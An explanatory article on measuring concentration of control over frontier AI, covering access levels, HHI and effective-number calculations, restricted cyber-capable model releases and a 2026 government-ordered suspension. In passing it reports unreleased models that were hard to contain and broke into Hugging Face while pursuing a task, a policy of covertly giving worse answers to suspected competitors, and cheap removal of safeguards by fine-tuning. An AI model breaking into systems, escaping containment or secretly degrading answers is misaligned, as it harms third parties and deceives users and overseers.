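# Measuring how concentrated control over frontier AI systems is: access, market share, decision authority and interoperability

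## What concentration of control means and how it is counted

Concentration of control over frontier AI is the extent to which a few companies, governments or individuals decide who may use frontier AI systems, on what terms and for how long. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and computers through which people use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these systems. Competition authorities, economists and AI governance researchers try to measure this concentration, but they do not all measure the same thing. Some count sales or users, some count computers, and some ask who has the right to make particular decisions.

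Measuring concentration of control mostly involves listing the people and organisations with access to a model and those with decision authority over it. Decision authority is the power to decide a question about a system (its training, release, price or withdrawal) or to veto the decision. If a developer withdrew a model tomorrow, an analyst would need both lists to work out who could still use it and who could have stopped the withdrawal.

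The two lists diverged in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, apparently because it had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The company complied with the order but disputed, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the finding justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, over 100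 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. For nearly three weeks no customer could use Fable 5, and the power to end the withdrawal lay with the government, which had neither built nor sold the model.

### Who holds which part

A single request to an AI system can pass through several companies. Suppose a lawyer types a question into a legal research tool. The firm that sells the tool may not own an AI model. It forwards the question through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model that its provider runs. The model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Running a frontier model also requires specialised chips in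 a data centre, which often belongs to another company. The seller of the tool, the operator of the API, the holder of the weights and the owner of the data centre can each stop the lawyer from getting an answer.

Some of these parts are held by very few companies. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different total. It credits three companies with roughly two-thirds of the world's *cloud* computing, which includes a great deal of ordinary business software.

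Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that one organisation often fills several roles. For instance, a cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications. Counting the companies in each role separately and adding the totals would count such a company several times.

### Development, service and direction

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean different things. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates concentration of development (how few organisations build the leading models), of service provision (how few run them for others) and of control over the services (how few decide what tasks the AI performs). "Direction" is a clearer word than "control" for the third, since all three involve some kind of control.

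Any one of development, service provision and direction can be concentrated while another is not. If a single company trained the best model and licensed it to fifty hosting firms, development would be as concentrated as it could be, but service provision would not. If ten laboratories trained comparable models and all sold them through one cloud company, service provision would be concentrated instead. Direction could remain widely spread even if two providers served a billion people, as long as each person set the AI a different task. According to the post, at the time of writing, development was becoming concentrated, service provision was probably consolidating, and direction was still widely spread.

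A commenter objected that whoever controls development or hosting can cut off everyone downstream, so users direct the AI only as long as the provider lets them. The author replied that Amazon likewise has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it depends on customers' fees, so in practice it leaves customers free to run what they like. Contracts and law could protect users further, much as they protect bank account holders.

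For models that only the developer and its partners run, events have supported the commenter's view. Fable 5's users had wide freedom to direct it on 11 June 2026 and none on 13 June. Anthropic's dependence on their fees did not protect them, because the order came from a government that did not depend on those fees. The author had allowed for something like this, saying that a government could always nationalise AI, and that such a case would show a mistake about who was really in control, not a fault in the categories. That is a fair defence, but anyone measuring control still has to avoid the mistake. The simplest way is to record who sets the tasks separately from who can end the service.

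One government can pressure many developers at once, so direction can be concentrated even when development and hosting are both spread out. The commenter went too far in adding that it could not be. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request is weaker than an order (Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily), but a count of developers would miss both. The relevant count is of independent parties, meaning people or organisations whose decisions about the system no other party on the list can direct. Two companies can be independent in setting prices but not in deciding on a release. Company and competition law have their own tests of independence.

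### When concentration becomes extreme

Most concentration is of the familiar commercial kind. Stead and Hobbs set out to define the far end of the scale. They take power to be an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Extreme AI-driven power concentration then has three components:

- AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
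- That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

They name unequal access to advanced models as one route to acquiring power. The gap could open gradually, as one laboratory or country builds on a lead; rapidly, if AI begins to improve itself in one place; or instantly, if somebody hacks the systems, gives them secret loyalties or seizes them by law or force. Counting who has access to which models is directly relevant to this route.

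Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic gain. Every access measure would show no problem in that case. Their account of entrenchment includes societies that come to depend on AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared, so being able to change supplier is itself a safeguard. The definition sets no numerical threshold for any of its components, so a high market share alone cannot show that a case meets it.

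### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from using a chat window to having a copy of the model. The table lists the main levels in rough order of depth.

| Access level | What the holder can do | Can the developer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Put requests to the AI through an app or website, within the product's rules | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| API | Build other software on the model and send it requests in bulk | Yes; the developer can also monitor, slow or alter the service |
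| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, which changes its behaviour | Yes, if the adapted model stays on the developer's computers |
| Inspection by evaluators | Test the model, sometimes before release and sometimes with a view of its internal workings | Yes; access normally lasts days or weeks |
| Possession of weights | Run, study, alter and copy the model | Not in practice, once the weights are public |

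A company that offers a model through an API can do more than grant or refuse access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how a developer can use an API to track users, watch for risky behaviour and cap the rate of requests. The developer can also change what the API offers. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the addresses through which software reached GPT-3.5. The applications' makers still had access to AI, but no longer through the interface they had built on.

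Access to fine-tuning can let the holder remove a developer's safeguards, as experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) show. Lermen and colleagues removed them from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, using less than 200 US dollars of computing. Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning API. That developer can delete the altered version, but Meta cannot reach copies on other people's machines.

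Evaluators are a special case because their access gives them knowledge and little else. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending requests and reading the outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, such as the model's intermediate calculations) and white-box access (full access to the internals, with the ability to fine-tune). Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, and only briefly. The evaluation organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. The developer decides how much access evaluators get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found. An evaluator may learn that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release unless a law or contract gives it that power, so by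 default it belongs on neither of the two lists.

The colour labels do not mean the same thing everywhere. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, instructions and records that a business has when it deploys another firm's model, without any view of the model's internals. An outside regulator investigating after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get further.

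Possession of the weights is the only level of access that remains after a developer withdraws a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall them after release. The chain the commenter described breaks here, at least for the version already downloaded, but the developer still decides whether to publish the next one.

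People who can download a model may still be unable to use it, because the largest models need more computing power than most people or firms have. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats release and access separately, and judges access by the resources a model demands, how technically usable it is and how useful it is for the purpose. Within those limits, open weights do spread control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among their benefits and puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. It also warns that publishing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, and that keeping others closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

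### From a list of holders to a number

Suppose the list of holders is settled, and each has a share of something: revenue, users, requests or chips. The most common summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the 40 per cent firm alone supplies more than half of the total. Competition authorities set legal thresholds on this scale.

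The effective number of firms is easier to picture than the HHI. It is one divided by the HHI, with shares written as fractions. The HHI here is then 0.30, and 1 / 0.30 is about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 firms of equal size. The calculation works because $n$ equal firms always give an HHI of $1/n$.

Two other measures are common. The top-firm share is the largest single share, here 40 per cent. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are across everyone on the list, from 0 when all are equal to nearly 1 when one holder among many has everything. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) builds it from the gaps between every pair of holders. With shares written as fractions, the calculation comes down to adding up the gaps, counting each pair once, and dividing by the number of holders:

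$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|$$

The four firms form six pairs, whose gaps add up to 1, so the coefficient is 1 / 4, or 0.25.

Small changes to the example show how differently these measures behave.

| Market | Names | Top-firm share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent | 4 | 40% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| The same four, plus 96 firms with almost no sales | 100 | 40% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
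| The two smallest of the four merge | 3 | 40% | 3,400 | 2.9 | 0.07 |

The Gini coefficient nearly quadruples when 96 tiny firms enter, though customers are no better or worse off, and it falls when a merger leaves them with less choice. The effective number is therefore a better guide to how many real alternatives exist. Before calculating it, we need to establish which firms are independent. If one owner could direct both of the smallest firms without a formal merger, the correct effective number would already be 2.9, as in the merger row.

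A simple count of organisations misleads for the same reason. Cen and colleagues searched public documents for relationships between organisations in AI, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. They found 1,204 companies linked by AI models, but an effective number of only about 27.6. Even that figure is probably too high, because it is based on shares of reported relationships, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration across the whole network has been rising, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the effective number all drifted upwards between December 2022 and June 2026. But a rising effective number points to less concentration. The number of organisations in the network also grew, and a long tail of small newcomers can raise the Gini coefficient, as in the table.

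It is sometimes unclear who should be credited with a model's downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Many of those models are adaptations of somebody else's, and the paper treats crediting either the adapter or the original developer as valid. When downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 were credited to the adapter, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share at 16.4 per cent, followed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 9.6 per cent. Crediting the original developers instead would divide lmstudio-community's share among the companies whose models it repackages.

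## Restricted releases: counting who can use the most capable models

Anyone can look up how many downloads an open-weight model has had, but when a developer gives a model only to organisations it has picked, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes about those organisations. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, to a few dozen organisations and said it had no plans for general release. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic did not state on the model's product page how many applicants it had accepted.

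### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic gave the model only to a group of organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing.

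The announcement of 7 April named Anthropic and eleven outside partners. The partners were the three big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40" unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to at least 52. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the initial group at "roughly 50", while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) gave a figure of about 40, perhaps because it left out the launch partners. Using the Axios figure would undercount the group by more than a fifth, and counting only the published names would miss more than three-quarters of it.

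The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this work to include testing compiled programs without the source code and running penetration tests (simulated attacks). It offered up to 100 million US dollars in usage credits, after which partners would pay 25 dollars per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and 125 dollars per million it produced. They could access the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also used the model themselves.

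On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so this figure counts invitations. The number of users on 2 June was between 50 and 200, probably nearer 50. Axios also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

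### From a partner list to an application form

On 9 June Anthropic upgraded its Glasswing partners to the next model, Mythos 5. They had it for three days before the US government's order cut off every customer.

When Mythos 5 came back, the government controlled the list of organisations that could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described a 26 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick waived the export licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. Lutnick reserved the right to change the names "at any time". The first list covered only US organisations, so partners in other countries apparently had to wait until the government lifted the controls altogether.

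In August Anthropic added a more limited kind of access, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers of its Claude Security product could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not send the model their own requests. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle. It reasoned that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask for an attack. Any count needs to list these customers separately, because they benefit from Mythos but cannot direct it.

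On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications to its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. All three include the recent Mythos models, and existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
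| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, developing working attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps to review each case |

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a second way to get access, a verification programme for life scientists, and lists prices of 8 and 40 dollars per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

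These changes make users harder to count. In April every user was an organisation, but under the October rules an individual researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply for Defense Access and, if approved, would count the same as a national bank in a simple total. Counting organisations is also harder, because Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations that must apply separately, so a tally of approved applications would count some companies twice.

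The advantage of vetted access is also less obvious. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and their scores differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. So in November 2026 any customer could use Anthropic's most capable released model for most purposes, but only approved applicants could use it for some work in cybersecurity and biology. Counts of who can use the model therefore need to be specific to a purpose.

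### OpenAI's tiers

Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme was growing in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the programme's highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, the version with fewer restrictions on security work, so the fair comparison is between those tiers and Anthropic's Glasswing. Comparing the whole programme with Anthropic's 50 organisations would suggest a difference of a hundred times or more, but it would include people who could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

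The difference between tiers can be very large. By August OpenAI had two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Red gives them models trained specially for that work. OpenAI tested how often each tier's models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

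The test measured whether the model would respond, and OpenAI chose the kind of requests that Red is meant for. Blue still helps its users a good deal with everyday defensive work. For the riskiest tasks, though, Blue users were hardly better off than the public, so a combined total of Blue and Red users would be close to meaningless.

Belonging to a tier may not be enough to get access either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group within Daybreak Red, with the rest of the tier to follow over the following weeks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). By default, API requests had to come from approved networks. Google also gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. Staged access is now common enough that any count of who has access needs a date, and for a new model probably the exact day.

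### Models that stay inside the company

Some models have no outside users to count. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

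Mills' sources are mostly anonymous, and they have an interest in the debate. But some of the unreleased models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face in July. Riley reports that they were running as agents in OpenAI's test environments and pursuing a task they had been set. Hugging Face did not use those models, so it would not have appeared on any list of people with access to them.

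An internal model counts as having one independent party with access, however many employees can use it, because the company can direct them all. It is important to include the developer's own use in the data. An analyst who counts only customers will omit internal models, so measured concentration may fall as real concentration rises.

Some people quoted by Mills want the leading companies to keep their most advanced models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. That would extend the arrangement Anthropic made for Claude Security to a much wider range of work. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a reason for caution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

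Records of access should also include how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. The public release date can be misleading, since many of the Glasswing partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. A better record would give the dates of each model's first use inside the company, first use by an outsider and general release, though people outside the company usually know only the last.

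### What evaluators add

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to some of these systems in order to test them. OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that both could test the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards. In the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, the institute, the US government and several private organisations tried to break that model's safeguards. They and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

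The testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests, but none found one. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The government still issued its order, apparently over a much narrower technique. The tests had shown several outside bodies how well Fable's safeguards worked, but they did not settle whether Fable could stay on the market.

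Evaluators do not count as users, but the record should list them on a separate line, with the version they tested, how long they had it and what they were allowed to publish. This distinguishes a model that several independent bodies have examined from one that only its developer has seen. The version matters because a test of Fable's safeguards provides little information about Mythos, which lacks some of them.

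### A procedure for counting

These cases suggest the following steps.

1. **Fix the system and the date.** "Mythos" is too vague. Mythos 5 had a small group of users on 11 June, no customers on 13 June and about 100 approved organisations at the end of the month.
2. **List the parties that have access on that date.** Leave out invitations and pending applications. Include the developer in the list, but report it separately.
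3. **Merge affiliates.** Take out companies that the developer controls, and fold each subsidiary into its parent. The merged party keeps the deepest access that any of its members has. A minority shareholding, such as Amazon's or Google's in Anthropic, needs a closer look at the rights that come with it.
4. **Sort the parties by access level.** Someone who receives only finished results should not be in the same group as someone who can put any request to the model.
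5. **Mark what can be revoked, and by whom.** For Mythos 5 in late June, that meant both Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary.
6. **Report one count per level.** Do not add them up.

Suppose a developer publishes a list of 40 outside organisations with access to a restricted model. Six turn out to be affiliates of the developer, and four more are subsidiaries of other companies on the list. Of the rest, twelve can use the model only for set tasks, such as scanning their own code.

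| Step | Names removed | Names left |
|---|---|---|
| Published roster | – | 40 |
| Remove affiliates of the developer | 6 | 34 |
| Fold subsidiaries into listed parents | 4 | 30 |
| Move parties with set tasks to their own line | 12 | 18 |

The result is 18 independent parties with broad access and 12 with access for set tasks. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off all 30, so the number of outsiders who could keep using the model without its consent is zero. The report should include all of these figures, because the headline figure of 40 is more than twice the number with broad access.

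The subtraction works only if no name belongs to two groups. If two of the twelve organisations with set tasks were also affiliates of the developer, subtracting them twice would give 18 instead of 20. Going through the roster name by name is safer than subtracting totals.

Even a correct count gives a heavy user and an occasional one the same weight. If one of the 18 sent half of all requests and the other 17 shared the rest equally, the HHI would be about 0.26 and the effective number only 3.8. Developers have the records to calculate this, but outsiders generally do not.

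The count for Glasswing in April depends heavily on the fourth step of the procedure. Outside analysts can't tell which of the 40 or so unnamed organisations are affiliates that should be counted as one, so "roughly 50" is best read as an upper limit. All the organisations in the count had access for defensive security work. If "set tasks" means only limits in the software, they had broad access, because they could send the model whatever they liked. If it also covers limits in the terms of access, none of them did. Both readings are reasonable, but the analyst has to apply the same one to every developer. The software reading is easier to check from outside.

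### Should so few have access?

The main argument for restricting releases is that defenders need a head start. When a model can find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, releasing it to everyone on the same day favors attackers, because they need only one unfixed flaw while defenders have to fix them all. Repairs are also slow. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Giving the people who maintain important software access a few months early could prevent attacks that cause irreversible damage.

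People who are not on the list also benefit, because a repair to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. By early June, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it, but a group of 50 that includes the makers of the main operating systems and browsers can plausibly help billions of people.

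Vetting users is a sensible response when vetting requests does not work. A developer could release the model to everyone and block harmful requests, but a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask for exactly the same thing. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities to everyone. Fable 5, which came out a week later, avoided the problem by also blocking much legitimate security work, and many users complained.

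A restriction can also be temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, which would end the head start. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The move from a chosen group in April to open applications in October is consistent with that statement and counts in the company's favour.

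In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. He objects that centralising access lets a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may pursue. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he thinks many of the companies' leaders are thoughtful people.

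Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objected mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. Although the example doesn't involve hacking, it shows how a power that seems justified for security can also serve a commercial interest.

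He also argues that restriction can make AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only the employees of a few companies can study the most advanced models, fewer people will notice what is wrong with them. This argument is weaker against a restriction on cyberattacks than against one on AI research in general, because some outsiders want to exploit the mistakes.

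The wider access of October 2026 does not address Konwinski's objection. Anthropic still decides on every application, with the US government's help in the top tier, and would do so even if the programme had 10,000 members. Rejected applicants can only reapply to Anthropic. In April, the company suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might be the right one to run such large security projects in the medium term. That would partly address his objection, but six months later Anthropic was still running the programme itself.

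Konwinski's own remedy is a research commons, a publicly and privately funded institution where leading researchers could work at the frontier without joining one of the companies. He admits that it could not match their budgets. It would also need state-of-the-art models, and only the companies could give it access to the closed ones. Unless governments required them to do so, or open-weight models were good enough, the commons would at first need the same permission that he wants researchers to be able to work without. If it did obtain models as dangerous as Mythos, it would have to vet its own members, and he does not say who would do this.

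Security concerns seem to justify delaying access to particular abilities, especially when the developer says what would end the delay. They do not show that the developer alone should decide who gets access.

### What a roster leaves out

Counting who has access doesn't measure whether those users can do anything the developer dislikes. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full at every tier of its verification programme. By default, members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems, and in most cases Anthropic keeps their data to monitor for misuse.

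A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients send requests to the model. Some of these limits have an obvious security purpose. But Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so a firm with a competing product may have to ask a rival for permission to use the best model. That firm may not be free to compete using Mythos, but it would still count as an independent party under the procedure because Anthropic cannot direct its other decisions.

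Counting approved users can also overstate access. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be refused when they do permitted work. Users can at least see those refusals, but under the policy that Konwinski criticised, a researcher could have remained an approved user and received poorer answers without knowing why. Detecting this would require sending the same requests from several accounts and comparing the results, which few customers have any reason to do.

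Interviews would help with the rest. An analyst could ask each organisation what lawful work it had wanted to do with the model but could not, and whether a refusal, a contract or fear of losing access had stopped it. Fear is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because an organisation that never tries anything the developer might object to will have no refusals to report.

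## Market shares of AI models and concentration among their suppliers

Competition authorities usually measure concentration from the supply side, by calculating each supplier's market share and combining the shares into an HHI. Shares are hard to calculate for AI models because some developers charge for each request, some give the weights away, and some build a model into a search engine or an office program without charging for it separately. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers turnover, token volume, model downloads and web traffic as possible measures, and finds that it is difficult to get data that cover the whole market in comparable units.

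### Which products compete

A company's market share depends on what the total includes. Suppose company A's closed model processes 60 billion tokens a day and company B's processes 40 billion. Four other developers publish open-weight models. Cloud companies process 60 billion tokens a day for customers with these models, and firms that run them on their own computers process another 90 billion. The four developers' models split both amounts equally.

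| What counts as the market | A's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | 60% | 5,200 |
| Also open-weight models that cloud companies run for customers | 37.5% | 2,383 |
| Also open-weight models that firms run for themselves | 24% | 1,732 |

Developer A sells the same amount in every row. It dominates the first market, but in the third it is only the largest of six developers.

The standard way to choose between the rows is the hypothetical monopolist test, in which an analyst asks whether a single company that controlled every closed model could profitably raise the price by 5 per cent. If so many customers would leave that the rise lost money, closed models alone are too narrow a market, and the analyst adds the next-best substitute and repeats the test. For example, if a request costs the customer one dollar, of which 60 cents is profit over the cost of serving it, the rise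 increases the profit to 65 cents. The company then gains as long as it keeps more than 60/65 of its sales, which means losing less than about 7.7 per cent of them.

Published evidence on how many customers would leave is indirect. Open-weight models look close to closed ones in capability, at a lower price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but independent researchers Nagle and Yue had found something similar. According to MIT Sloan, they calculated that open models averaged 89.6 per cent of the performance of closed ones and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. They studied users of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, who could have cut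 their costs by more than 70 per cent by moving to better open models.

Most customers had not switched to open models, which weakens the case for putting open and closed models in one market. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* describes open models as underused given their cost and capabilities. If customers don't switch to save 70 per cent, they probably won't switch to avoid a 5 per cent price rise either. Perhaps benchmarks leave out something buyers care about, or perhaps switching is expensive. In either case, closed models could qualify as a separate market under the hypothetical monopolist test.

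More recent figures suggest the opposite. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent. Vercel's gateway, like OpenRouter, serves software developers who want to reach many models through one connection. These developers can switch models more easily than most customers, so they are likely to switch earlier, and their choices are probably a poor guide to those of other customers.

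The market for AI models may be divided by use rather than between open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues' *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that no single model dominated across uses. A bank that needs a coding assistant and a publisher that needs translations may be choosing among different models, so one developer could dominate coding without being an option for translation.

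Downloads and hosted services are different products even when the model is the same. Few small firms can run a large model themselves, so most will not respond to a higher API price by downloading weights. But a hosting company can download the same weights and sell access to them, which limits what developers of closed models can charge. It seems best to count hosted open-weight models in the same market as closed ones, treat downloads as an input to that market, and report private use separately.

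Market shares also depend on whether a table credits usage to a model's developer or to the company that hosts it. If an American host serves a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, the host, not DeepSeek, sets the price and can end the service. A table of shares by developer would still credit DeepSeek with the tokens that host serves. This is reasonable for measuring whose models people use, but it overstates DeepSeek's control over that use.

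### What the four measures cover

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | What customers pay | Free use, free weights and models bundled into other products |
| Token volume | How much text models process | Differences in price and value between tokens; use outside the service that publishes the count |
| Downloads | Demand for copies of open-weight models | Every closed model; how much anyone uses a copy |
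| Web traffic | Visits to chatbot websites | API use, phone apps and models inside other products |

Revenue is the measure closest to what competition authorities use in other markets, but little revenue data is available for AI. The OECD acknowledges in a 2026 policy brief that data on AI market shares are difficult to obtain. Even where companies publish revenue, an analyst has to avoid counting the same money twice, because a cloud company that resells a developer's model passes part of the price on to the developer.

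Tokens are easier to count, but their price varies widely. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed models of comparable intelligence. Open models account for 56 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway, but would account for only 11 per cent of spending there if that ratio held. If they instead cost 60 per cent as much as closed models, which is Mozilla's ratio, they would account for 43 per cent of spending. Neither ratio describes Vercel's actual customers, so these figures are illustrations, but they show that shares of tokens and revenue can differ greatly.

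Token counts also give a larger market share to developers whose models do long automated tasks. The OECD notes that AI agents increase the intensity of use by orders of magnitude. A few thousand programmers running agents all day could therefore use more tokens than millions of people asking a chatbot simple questions.

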